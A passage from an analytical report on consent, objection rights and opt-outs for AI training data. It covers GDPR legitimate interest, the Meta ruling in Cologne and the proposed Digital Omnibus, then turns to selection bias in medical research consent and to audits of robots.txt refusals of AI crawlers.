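The commentator in the National Law Review finds the comparison weak. The Court could be flexible with search engines because the operator can always undo the harm by removing the link from its results. A developer cannot remove a person's data from a finished model so simply. This is the best argument against the Board's approach, and its strength depends on whether developers can reliably remove data from trained weights.

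Strict filtering has a drawback too, because Article 9 covers much of what people discuss when they disagree or need help. A developer that removes every post about illness, faith, sexuality or politics but keeps recipes and product reviews loses much of its alignment-relevant data. Removing only names and identifying details would lose much less, though a patient may still be identifiable without her name if she has a rare disease and lives on a small island.

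### How an objection differs from withdrawing consent

People who never gave consent cannot withdraw it, but Article 21 gives them a right to object when a developer relies on legitimate interest or a public task. They must give grounds relating to their particular situation. The developer must then stop using their data unless it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override their interests, or needs the data for legal claims. These conditions do not apply to objections to direct marketing, which the developer must always accept.

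If the carer had ticked a box allowing a developer to train on her posts, she could later withdraw her consent without giving a reason, and the developer would have to accept that. If the developer had relied on legitimate interest instead, she could object, but she might have to explain that an abusive former husband could recognise her story, and the developer could still refuse if its reasons were strong enough. Many developers accept objections without asking for reasons, which is simpler and helps them with the balancing test.

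Withdrawing consent leaves earlier use of the data lawful, and an objection applies only from when the person makes it. Either can create a duty to erase the person's data, which a developer can do easily only before training. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 separately addresses models whose developers had no valid legal basis from the start.

To object, people must also know that somebody has collected their data. Developers that scrape must normally inform people, but the GDPR excuses them from individual notices where these would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* reports that they must still publish a notice on their own websites. Few members of a carers' forum will read the privacy notices of companies they have never dealt with. Those who do may find that the developer has removed nicknames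 from the posts, which protects members but makes their posts hard to find, so they would probably have to send the developer the text itself.

For these reasons, a low number of objections is poor evidence that people agree. It may only mean that they don't know.

### Meta's use of public posts

The leading German ruling concerns Meta, which could have asked its users for consent. In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, starting on 27 May. A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an urgent order to stop the training, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the application on 23 May.

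The court accepted training as a legitimate interest and found that Meta had no less intrusive way to achieve its aim as effectively. It therefore judged necessity for the collection as a whole. In balancing the interests, it considered that Meta would use only posts that anyone, including search engines, could already find, and would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. It also considered that Meta had notified users in the apps and by other means, where it could reach them, and that they could object or make their posts private before training began.

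The court found that users who wrote about their own health in public posts had made that sensitive data public themselves. For third parties whom users mentioned, it reasoned along the lines of *GC and Others* that the prohibition on processing sensitive data would take effect when the person asked Meta to remove the data. This places the burden of asking on people who may not have an account and may never see the post.

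The ruling carries limited weight. The judges made a quick assessment in urgent proceedings, with no appeal and no opportunity to refer questions to the Court of Justice. The ruling covered only public posts, not private messages, about which Ireland's regulator made a statement in December 2026. It is also of limited use for judging scraping, because Meta had direct relationships with millions of users and could notify them, while the developer in the forum example has no such relationships. The Board's guidelines on scraping do not cover an organisation's use of its own users' data.

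The Cologne judges also took account of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. Meta postponed its plan in 2024 at the Commission's request, and later extended the notice period and made its objection form easier to use. After these changes, the Commission did not block the training. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Commission's report on its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025, describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which the regulator influences a product before the company starts using the data.

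The Data Protection Commission describes a legal-basis assessment that considers the company's interests and whether the use is necessary, then balances these against people's rights, with particular attention to children. Its guidance covers the right to object separately, alongside transparency and data minimisation, so a company cannot substitute an objection form for the assessment. Because supervision is voluntary and comes before any formal inquiry, the Commission's decision not to intervene is weaker evidence of legality than a ruling would be.

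### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers may soon amend the GDPR to cover legitimate interest for AI explicitly. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws. Its new Article 88c would have confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions, saw no need for the article in their joint opinion of February 2026.

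The member states, who negotiate in the Council of the EU, rejected the article in their April draft, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June Denmark complained that without the article there was hardly "any real simplification" left for AI (Council of the EU, *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026). The Irish government, which took over the chair in July, then brought the idea back as Article 88bis.

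EU ambassadors agreed the Council's text on 21 October 2026, and officials circulated it the next day as document ST 14756/2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, explains that the text is a negotiating mandate. Talks can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament and Council must then agree on one text and formally adopt it.

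Article 88bis and the Council's proposed changes to the rules on sensitive data are therefore not law, and the existing GDPR still applies in full. A separate part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026.

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Council's position on Article 88bis, which would let organisations use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest under Article 6. Safeguards and the right to object would apply whatever legal basis they chose. Sensitive data could remain in training data only if its presence was incidental and residual. An organisation that found any would have to delete it or, where that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This resembles the Board's reading of *GC and Others*, but developers would have the advantage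 of seeing it written into legislation.

The Commission presents the whole package as a way to cut compliance costs, saving €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), though that figure covers much more than AI training. Irish minister Thomas Byrne, speaking for the Council, also promised lower costs, along with more "competitiveness and innovation" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). In an earlier draft, the Council argued that businesses need more available data and that the changes would maintain the highest standard of protection. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) supports the provision because legal uncertainty has held back European developers.

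The Austrian privacy organisation noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the plan "digital expropriation". It reads Article 88bis as automatically assuming that a company's interest in AI prevails, even when the data comes from people who were never its customers or from posts they wrote decades ago. It says the Council's safeguards mostly restate existing duties, and it expects large American and Chinese companies to benefit most because few European firms have as much data or capital. The digital rights network EDRi, in *The Digital Omnibus*, makes the narrower criticism that the article could create a presumption that large-scale data reuse is acceptable.

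The dispute is over whether Article 88bis would settle only the purpose test or the balancing test as well. Cornelißen thinks the balancing test would still apply, because it is part of the legal basis the article refers to. That is the more natural reading, and it makes "automatically" too strong. But EDRi's worry remains, because a court weighing a carer's privacy against a chatbot company's interest might well give that interest more weight if legislators had singled out AI for approval. If the article had no such effect, it would add little to what regulators already accept, and it would be hard to see where the promised savings on AI would come from.

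Noyb's argument about who benefits is strongest for data that only a platform holds, such as decades of Facebook posts. It is weaker for open web pages, since a small European developer can download Common Crawl as easily as Google can, and may gain more from legal certainty because it has fewer lawyers. EPIC's objection is more fundamental. If EPIC is right that scraping for AI is nearly always unlawful today, Article 88bis would legalise a practice that regulators should have stopped. The Council regards the article as clarifying a practice that was already permissible.

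The right to object could also change. The Commission's original proposal included an unconditional right, so a person would not have to give reasons. According to Noyb, the Council's version instead refers to Article 21, under which a developer can refuse an objection. That difference may matter more than the new legal basis to someone who wants her posts left out of training data.

Noyb credits Germany with supporting the text, but Rudl reports that Germany voted against it, together with Austria and Estonia. The German government wanted stronger protection for trade secrets, according to Cornelißen, and was not seeking more privacy. Noyb complains in *KI* (2026) that Germany had asked in September for weaker rights to information and correction against AI companies.

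The copyright opt-out and the two main GDPR bases compare as follows under current law.

| Rule | Who decides | If nobody speaks up | What a person can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright opt-out | The rightholder, often through a website or platform | Commercial mining is allowed | Permission for future copying, by reserving the work |
| GDPR consent | The person whose data it is | Use is not allowed on this basis | Consent, at any time and without reasons; earlier use stays lawful |
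| Legitimate interest | The developer first, then a regulator or court if somebody challenges it | Use is allowed if the developer passes the test | No consent to withdraw; the person can object, and the developer can refuse on compelling grounds |

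## Research consent and studies of who gives it

The journalist's article about the rare disease also quotes a patient who had signed a consent form before answering questions for a university study. Researchers who study people normally have to ask for consent before they start, which neither the copyright opt-out nor legitimate interest requires. Hospitals have counted who agrees, who refuses and who never answers, so medicine has the best evidence of how asking for consent changes a dataset.

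### What a participant agrees to

Informed consent is agreement that a person gives freely after learning what a study involves. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, trace the requirement to the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, which followed harmful and sometimes lethal experiments on people during and after the Second World War. Consent was meant to protect people from being experimented on. It does less to protect medical records, because a hospital keeps them, and thieves can steal them, whether or not the patient agrees to research.

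A study normally also needs approval from an ethics committee, which reviews the risks and the consent form before recruitment begins. Participants may withdraw later without giving a reason, though few do. In a German COVID-19 project described in *Ethical and coordinative challenges in setting up a national cohort study*, 24 of 1,707 patients had withdrawn. *Unleashing the potential of AI for pathology* warns that when a patient withdraws, researchers may have to remove the patient's data from their databases and from every model trained on it.

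A consent form for one study is little use to a researcher who later has a new question. Broad consent solves this with one agreement that covers future projects in a stated field. Under dynamic consent, researchers instead ask participants again as new projects arise. The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a factsheet on its draft guidelines, gives the example of a hospital network that asks patients for broad consent across several medical disciplines. To make up for the vagueness, an ethics committee reviews each project and the consent expires after five years.

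According to Cuatrecasas' *Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research*, the field named in a consent must be more specific than "scientific research", and researchers should check each new project against the original consent. The quoted patient's form might therefore allow a model that predicts how her disease will progress, but probably not a general chatbot.

Some rules let researchers use data without asking for consent. The Dutch code of conduct for health research allows this if asking would burden the patient too much, if the group is too large for the care provider to ask, or if the answers would be too few or too selective for researchers to correct for the bias. The research must still be in the public interest, and patients must not have objected. A developer training AI on web data could easily meet the condition about size, but would find it harder to show a public interest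 and to give people a realistic chance to object.

Cancer registries can depend heavily on such exemptions. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that when Hamburg introduced a consent requirement, registrations fell by 70% and research on the registry stopped. Saxony legally requires doctors to report cases. Patients can object, but this only restricts the use of identifiable details, according to *A user-driven consent platform for health data sharing in digital health applications*.

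### Research under the GDPR

Consent to take part in a study is separate from GDPR consent to the use of personal data. A patient may agree to be interviewed while the university relies on public interest as its legal basis for using the interview data.

The GDPR relaxes some rules for research but requires safeguards under Article 89(1), such as collecting no more data than necessary and replacing names with codes where possible. Organisations normally have to check whether a new use of data is compatible with the purpose for which they collected it, but the GDPR presumes that research is compatible. In an example from the EDPB, a private institute that lawfully collected social media posts to study a dialect may reuse them without this check to develop an app for research on helping people spell that dialect.

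The institute still needs a legal basis for the new use, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) stresses. The presumption also does not apply in reverse. Anyone who wants to use research data for another purpose, such as training a commercial chatbot on a university's collection of dialect posts, must first make a full compatibility assessment.

Researchers can also refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research. In another of the Board's examples, a developer who has changed their first name asks an institute to remove the old name from a historical record of a software project. The institute may refuse, because altering the record would defeat the purpose of the study. A university training a language model would struggle to make the same argument about one person's posts, since removing them before training would barely affect the result.

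Whether AI training counts as research depends on the project. The Board's draft guidelines list six factors, including verifiability, independence and a contribution to society's general knowledge. A company can meet them, but one that keeps its data and methods secret would struggle to show that its work is verifiable. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) gives 25 June 2026 as the deadline for comments on the draft.

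The Digital Omnibus would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, expects this definition to influence copyright law too, where the text and data mining exception for research organisations relies on the same undefined idea. The research association Science Europe was still asking legislators to define research by its methods rather than by its expected contribution to innovation in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* of 27 November 2026.

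### When the data belongs to a community

If one person on an island joins a genetic study, the findings also describe neighbours who were not asked. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, address this problem for Indigenous peoples. Under these principles, a people should benefit from data about its members, lands and language, and should have authority over how others use it, even if individuals have agreed. The principles have no legal force of their own.

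Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, took a similar approach to recorded speech. In 2018 it invited people to read sentences aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had recorded some 300 hours, which Te Hiku used to build a speech recogniser. It turned down companies that wanted the recordings and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which it looks after the data and permits uses that benefit Māori. An organisation close to the speakers would judge each use, so they did not have to foresee every one. This partly answers Pistilli and Trevelin's scope problem.

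The licence covers only Te Hiku's recordings. OpenAI's 2022 paper on its speech model Whisper lists more than a thousand hours of Māori audio from the web. Te Hiku could withhold its own collection, but it could not stop developers from using other recordings of the language. Community consent also needs someone with the standing to give it. Māori tribes have institutions that can claim that standing, but the carers' forum in the earlier example has none, and its members may disagree.

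### How asking changes a dataset

De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies in which researchers asked to reuse existing health records. In the 13 that used only an opt-in, 84% of some 72,400 people agreed, but the rates in individual studies ranged from 19% to 99%. Three large studies, in which researchers asked people during a phone interview or a hospital visit, included more than four-fifths of these people. In the other ten, about 66% agreed.

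How people were asked made a large difference to whether they consented. When asked by post to opt in, 56.5% agreed. People gave broad consent more often than consent to a single study (90% against 79%), but in the studies of broad consent they were mostly asked in hospital or as they entered care, which may explain the gap.

Only one study in the review compared opt-in with opt-out. Australian researchers wrote to 1,129 mothers about linking their babies' vaccination and hospital records, and randomly assigned each mother to opt-in or opt-out. The consent rate was 21% among mothers who had to reply to agree and 95.6% among those who had to reply to refuse, because 4.4% of the second group refused.

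In the opt-in group, mothers with a university education were more than three times as likely to agree as those who had left school by about 16. Mothers in the highest income bracket were twice as likely to agree as those in the lowest. The opt-out group showed no significant difference by education or income, although the researchers did not test whether the two procedures differed in bias. The review's finding that opt-in favours educated and richer people is based on few studies. Only two measured education and two measured income, and one of the income studies found no difference.

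Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *REPRESENT*, examined a request that Geneva's university hospital sent to 44,819 former inpatients for broad consent to research on their data. Of these, 23% signed, 6% refused and 64% did not answer. The remaining letters never reached the patients.

Among the patients who either signed or stayed silent, 52% were Swiss. The signing rate was 32.3% for Swiss patients and 19.9% for everyone else. The selection formula from the first section then gives the Swiss share of the signed sample:

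$$q(\text{Swiss}) = \frac{0.52 \times 0.323}{0.52 \times 0.323 + 0.48 \times 0.199} \approx 0.64.$$

This is consistent with the hospital's records, in which 64% of those who signed were Swiss. Language probably contributed, since the hospital first sent the form in French. Among French speakers, 29% signed, compared with 15% of patients whose language had no translated form.

Illness also affected consent, but not always in the same direction. In Geneva, 40% of cancer patients signed, compared with 20% of patients with dementia. *Health disparities and selection bias in obtaining broad consent* (Brütting, Moser and colleagues, 2025) found that 76% of consenters at a German group practice had a chronic condition, compared with 52% of the other patients. The staff may simply have asked the people they saw most often. By contrast, in a New Zealand breast cancer registry in de Man's review,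 cancer had spread in 13% of the patients who had not consented and 3% of those who had.

A skewed sample can also produce a false finding. In *The impact of consent on observational research*, Macleod and Watt (2008) returned to the records of women with breast cancer in Glasgow, whom they had originally studied without asking for consent. In the full records, radiotherapy was about as common among women from affluent areas (37%) as among women from deprived ones (41%). They then kept only the women who had later returned a questionnaire, as a stand-in for those who would have consented. Among these women the figures were 31% and 51%, a statistically significant difference that did not exist in the full group.

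The smaller sample also included none of the 50 women whose cancer was advanced at diagnosis, 40 of whom lived in deprived areas. Macleod and Watt rightly call their exercise a worst case, since many women were missing only because they had died or their doctors had not cooperated.

### Silence and refusal

Far more people ignored the Geneva letter than refused, so the 23% consent rate does not necessarily mean widespread opposition. The next table separates non-responses from refusals. It also includes Radboud, a Dutch hospital where Lutomski and Manders (2024) followed 101,437 new patients after it switched to opt-in consent (*From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data*).

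| Request | Agreed | Refused | Silent | Silence counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian opt-in letter | 21% | None recorded | 79% | No |
| Australian opt-out letter | No reply needed | 4% | 96% | Yes |
| Geneva letter | 23% | 6% | 64% | No |
| Radboud patient website and front desk | 65% | 8% | 27% | No |

Early in the project, Radboud staff tried to phone 700 patients who had not answered. Of the 363 who then made a decision, 87% agreed, almost the same rate as among all the patients who answered during the study. Many had missed the question or thought they had already agreed. Treating silence as a refusal was therefore wrong for most of the patients staff reached.

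Treating silence as agreement had misled the hospital too. Under Radboud's earlier opt-out, fewer than 1% of patients withdrew, but an internal check found that about nine in ten did not know about the reuse. When the hospital later asked everyone, 11% of those who answered refused. Some may have misunderstood the question. In the fertility department, the refusal rate was 17%, and Lutomski and Manders suspect that patients there feared research on their embryos, which the consent did not cover.

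Refusals and missing replies can also each skew a sample. Among patients born in Turkey, 20% refused and 32% did not answer, compared with 8% and 18% of those born in the Netherlands. A reminder in Turkish might reach the patients who did not answer, but there is less reason to expect it to change the minds of those who refused.

Swiss law treats refusals and silence differently. *Pain in Hospital* explains that Lausanne's university hospital reuses the records of patients who never answered but excludes those of patients who refused. The Geneva researchers likewise could compare patients who signed with those who never answered, but had no access to the refusers' records. The 52% in the calculation is therefore slightly uncertain, since the true Swiss share of the patients who received the letter would be 56% if all the refusers were Swiss and 49% if none were.

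England's national opt-out from the use of health records shows that publicity can quickly increase refusals. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, found that the share of patients opting out rose from 2.8% to 5.0% in June 2021, during a campaign against a planned national database. By January 2024 it had reached only 5.4%. In 2021 the rate ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, with no clear link to poverty. Earlier research suggested that a few medical practices had opted out all their patients by default, much as some web platforms do for their users.

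### From patients to web authors

Medical consent rates cannot predict how much of a training corpus would remain if its authors were asked for consent. Hospitals have a list of patients, so they can write to each one and work out who is missing from a study, but the web has no list of authors. An anonymous forum member may also have written one post or ten thousand, so the share of members who refuse may not match the share of text lost. If 5% of members refuse but wrote half the posts, the forum loses half its posts.

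The kinds of people who refuse may also differ. Poorer and less educated patients seem more likely to be missing from opt-in health research, whereas a website opt-out mostly removes the sites of owners who know how to refuse. The medical studies are therefore not evidence that opt-outs remove poorer people's views from training data.

A language model also has a different purpose from a medical study. Macleod and Watt wanted to know what proportion of women received radiotherapy, and an unrepresentative sample gave the wrong answer. A developer does not need text in proportion to the population, but a model can still learn a false association. Tazare and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which anxiety and a rare cancer are unrelated, but both affect whether people opt out. The two can then appear linked in the records that remain. Similarly, if satisfied patients let developers use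 their stories and patients with complaints did not, a model might associate a treatment with gratitude.

The loss of the advanced cancer cases in Glasgow applies most directly to AI training data, because a small group can disappear just as completely from a training corpus.

### Correcting the bias

Researchers can reweight a sample so that its known proportions match the population's. In Geneva, they could count each Swiss patient who signed as about 0.8 of a person and each foreign patient who signed as 1.3. This works if the foreign patients who signed resemble those who did not. The two groups may differ, since a form in French probably suited some foreign patients better than others.

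Statisticians disagree about how serious the remaining error is. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe an exchange in which Rothstein and Shoben argued that consent bias is usually small and partly correctable. Groenwold and colleagues showed that putting other plausible numbers into the same hypothetical study produces a very large bias. Groenwold's side has the stronger argument, because researchers cannot observe the outcomes of people who declined and so cannot confirm that the bias is small.

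Developers already reweight text by subject. They have an advantage over medical researchers because they could in principle measure what refusals would remove, using older web archives that contain many pages whose owners have since refused. But they can correct only for traits they have labelled, and topic labels would not show that complaints were missing from the data.

Bosmani and colleagues suggest considering an opt-out with strict ethical oversight instead. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will generally let people opt out of the reuse of their health records once the relevant provisions take effect. Researchers will have to work in secure computing environments and will be able to download only anonymous data. People may find an opt-out more acceptable after considering it. In *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy*,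 83% of a citizens' jury initially supported a simplified opt-in. After two days of discussion, 42% supported it and 79% supported an opt-out. Jurors could approve of more than one option.

European copyright law already gives web authors an opt-out, but without comparable safeguards. A developer can keep a training corpus in a secure environment, but it can't keep the model there if it releases the weights or sells access to a chatbot. An informed opt-out is realistic for platforms that can notify their users, but much less realistic for the open web.

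Improving how people are asked is the least controversial remedy. In de Man's review, postal opt-in studies that sent reminders had a consent rate of 75.5%, compared with 52.9% for those that didn't. *Comparison of the Response to an Electronic Versus a Traditional Informed Consent* found that patients gave full consent more often electronically than face to face, with fewer signs of selection. *Developing a Data Trust Model (Not Only) for Sleep Research* argues that most people are willing, and that the obstacle is the lack of a simple procedure for asking them within ordinary care. Reminders can create extra work, however. At Radboud, calls to the help desk rose from about 50 a day to 300 on the day after one went out.

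Calling a request an opt-out does little by itself to increase enrollment. In *Behavioral Economic Framing for Enrollment and Retention of Patients*, a trial of remote blood pressure monitoring, 37.5% of patients enrolled under an opt-out framing and 33.9% under an opt-in framing, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients in both groups still had to agree to take part. The jump from 21% to 95.6% in the Australian study occurred because the researchers counted silence as consent.

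Companies that run forums or chatbots could use the hospitals' methods with their own account holders, and some feedback datasets already rely on consent.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues would drop the consent requirement for research on records that carries minimal risk. They argue that people ought to help others when the benefit is great and the burden is tiny, as in saving a child from a shallow pond. The argument is persuasive for a study of drug side effects in a secure database but weaker for a commercial chatbot, because the chatbot's maker keeps part of the benefit and the model may compete with the journalist whose article it was trained on.

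## Web measurements of who opts out and which crawlers obey

AI developers don't ask each website owner for consent, so researchers measure opt-outs by counting robots.txt files that disallow AI crawlers. Their estimates range from under 1% to 60% of sites, mainly because they sampled different parts of the web.

### How refusals spread

In the first large audit, *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined about 14,000 web domains in three open training sets derived from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). They combined the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each set, about 3,950 after removing duplicates, with 10,000 domains drawn at random from those found in all three. They used the Internet Archive's old copies to track each site's robots.txt and terms of service month by month from 2016 to April 2024.

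In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three datasets came from domains that completely barred at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024 the share had risen to 5% to 7%. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to 20% to 33% within a year. The increase came right after OpenAI introduced GPTBot and Google introduced Google-Extended, which gave site owners specific names to block.

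Anyone with a copy of C4, which dates from 2019, can still train on pages whose owners have since refused. The audit measures what a developer would lose by crawling the same sites again and obeying their new rules. It counts a domain as restricted if it bars at least one of seven organisations, which overstates the loss for most of them. Among C4's largest domains, those barring OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens, those barring Anthropic 13.3% and those barring Meta 4.1%.

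Longpre and colleagues doubt that site owners meant to favour Meta. They think many owners had not heard of every crawler or could not keep their lists up to date. About 4.5% of websites barred names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own but did not bar ClaudeBot, the crawler Anthropic uses. Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, also found that owners respond to publicity. Popular sites that added GPTBot to their robots.txt files did so a median of 27 days after OpenAI announced it. For "anthropic-ai", a name with no official documentation, the median was 209 days.

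Large sites restrict crawlers far more often than small ones. In the 2024 audit, 26.5% of the 2,000 largest domains had a restrictive robots.txt, compared with 3.4% of the random sample. News sites led the increase in restrictions. Among the largest domains, the share of news tokens covered by a full refusal rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year. News supplied almost 40% of the tokens from C4's largest domains, yet fewer than 1% of the ChatGPT conversations that Longpre and colleagues classified were about news. A report on a flood or a trial can also help a model answer general questions, so the small share of conversations about news doesn't show that a model can do without newspapers.

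Growth has slowed since that first year. Cui and colleagues found that the naming of AI crawlers across several hundred of the most popular domains grew by 60% in the year to March 2024 and by 17% in the next thirteen months. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, found that some large sites had dropped their restrictions, probably after selling licences to AI companies. Many smaller businesses have never named AI crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reports that 467 of 569 startup companies named none in their robots.txt files on 7 October 2026.

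### Reputable news and misinformation

If reliable newspapers refuse and unreliable sites do not, a developer who respects refusals will collect a less accurate sample of the news. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) measured this difference in refusals across 4,079 sites, using grades from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose reviewers assess news outlets by hand for political bias and factual accuracy.

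The 3,369 sites in the reputable group had high or very high grades for factual reporting and high overall credibility, and were labelled pro-science, least biased, left-centre or right-centre. The 710 misinformation sites had low or very low factual grades and low credibility, and were labelled "questionable source" or "conspiracy-pseudoscience". Outlets with middling grades were in neither group, so the study compares only the two ends of the range.

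The team requested each site's robots.txt from seven places around the world and kept the most permissive valid response. They searched the valid files, from 3,179 reputable sites and 493 misinformation sites, for 63 AI crawler names. Among the reputable sites, 60.0% barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, and misinformation sites 0.77. The gap in blocking rates had grown quickly since September 2023, when archived files show rates of 23% and 4.6%.

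Popularity can explain only part of the difference. Well-known sites refuse more often and have staff to maintain such files, but 10 of the 14 misinformation sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues could reach in the web's 10,000 most visited domains placed no restriction on AI crawlers. Financial incentives may explain more, although the team did not test this. A newspaper can sell subscriptions and licences, while a site that wants to spread a message gains from being copied.

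Suppose a developer starts with the 3,672 sites that have valid files and drops every site that refuses any AI crawler. The permission rate is 0.400 for reputable sites and 0.909 for misinformation sites. The selection formula from the first section gives misinformation's new share:

$$q(\text{misinformation}) = \frac{0.134 \times 0.909}{0.134 \times 0.909 + 0.866 \times 0.400} \approx 0.26.$$

The share roughly doubles, from 13% to 26%. A developer need not be so strict, because a site that refuses OpenAI has not necessarily refused anyone else. A developer who trains only on Common Crawl's archive need only consider the sites that refuse CCBot, which in May 2025 were 48.3% of the reputable sites and 3.1% of the misinformation sites.

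| Sites the developer keeps | Reputable | Misinformation | Misinformation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a valid robots.txt | 3,179 | 493 | 13.4% |
| Those that do not fully bar CCBot | about 1,640 | about 480 | 22.5% |
| Those that do not fully bar any AI crawler | 1,271 | 448 | 26.1% |

The starting figure of 13% depends on how many sites of each kind the reviewers happened to grade, so it is not an estimate for the whole web. The ratio of the two permission rates, about 2.3, is more useful because the strict rule multiplies the odds of drawing a misinformation site by that factor, whatever the original mixture.

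The calculation also counts sites, but models train on tokens. If each reputable site held ten times as much text as each misinformation site, misinformation's share of the tokens would rise from 1.5% to 3.4%. That assumes the newspapers that opt out are no bigger than the others. If they are bigger, as the 2024 audit suggests, more reputable text would be lost.

Later quality filters may remove much of the misinformation. If a hypothetical filter discarded nine-tenths of the misinformation sites and one-tenth of the reputable ones, misinformation would make up 3.8% of the remaining sites for a developer that respected refusals under the strict rule, and 1.7% for one that did not. Respecting refusals would still more than double the share, but both shares would be much smaller than before filtering. Real filters could do better or worse. The Olmo 3 classifier, for example, does not check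 accuracy, so a well-written falsehood may pass.

A server can also refuse to deliver a page, whatever its robots.txt contains. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. Under the name Anthropic-AI, 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites refused. Misinformation sites are therefore less open than their robots.txt files indicate, possibly because their servers reject all unfamiliar bots. The doubling in the worked example is thus too pessimistic for some crawlers.

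The study also did not examine any company's training data. A newspaper that blocks a crawler may have sold its archive to the crawler's developer, in which case its articles would be in the training data anyway.

### Whose decision an opt-out records

News publishers seem to choose their crawler rules deliberately. In June 2024, journalists reported that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt. In July, apparently in response, 26 reputable news sites that had given the crawler partial access barred it completely.

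The owner of a small online shop is less likely to opt out. Lawenda surveyed ordinary websites by visiting every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists derived mainly from Common Crawl's records for July to September 2026. In October, 3,445,751 of them responded. A site counted as opting out if it barred a named generative AI crawler from the whole site or used another recognised signal, such as the line that refuses training or a plain sentence in robots.txt. Of the sites that responded, 45,837 (1.3%) opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

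Lawenda then worked out who had written each signal. Platforms and hosting companies generate robots.txt files from templates, so a file that matches a template can be traced to the company that generated it. Company documentation and archived copies showed whether the opt-out was on by default or the owner had to switch it on. Defaults accounted for 78% of Czech opt-outs, 71% of Slovak ones and between 15% and 20% in the other three countries.

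A single company can therefore create most of a country's refusals. Without the default that Shoptet introduced for its online shops, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, near the German level. In Lawenda's statistical model, platforms account for 90% of the difference between the two countries, so the higher Czech rate is not a sign of Czech hostility to AI.

Lawenda opened a trial Shoptet shop on 5 November 2026 and found the option to refuse AI training already selected. A new shop owner who left the setting alone that day would have refused training, perhaps without ever learning of it, which is an example of delegated consent.

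Few site owners change the default setting for AI crawlers. The block is active on 95.2% of shops on IdoSell, a Polish platform that blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant decides otherwise, but on only 0.19% of sites on Squarespace, where owners must switch it on. Merchants who care about AI might choose one platform over another, but differences in opinion probably don't explain a 500-fold gap.

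The absence of an opt-out is equally weak evidence of an owner's choice, because sites on a platform that writes no signal stay open to AI crawlers by default. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Many wanted to use it against AI crawlers once they learned what it does, although most did not trust AI companies to respect it. A default that refuses training would presumably have suited many of them. It might not suit a shopkeeper who hopes that chatbots will recommend the shop, although Shoptet's default refuses only training.

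The legal standing of these defaults is unsettled. In the Kneschke case, the picture agency that reserved the photographer's rights had a licence under a contract with him. A hosting company that applies a default setting to thousands of customers has a weaker claim to act for them, and a still weaker claim to act for a guest author whose article appears on a customer's site.

Delegated opt-outs also remove different text than newspapers' opt-outs do. Most Czech ones come from online shops, so a developer who respects them loses mainly product pages, which probably teach a model little about honesty or how people treat one another. If a company that hosts blogs or support forums adopted the same default, thousands of first-person accounts could leave the corpus in a week, in a language that may have few of them.

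### The refusals that Common Crawl cannot show

Researchers who take their list of sites from Common Crawl undercount the sites that refuse crawlers. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites that bar it rarely enter the archive or any list drawn from it.

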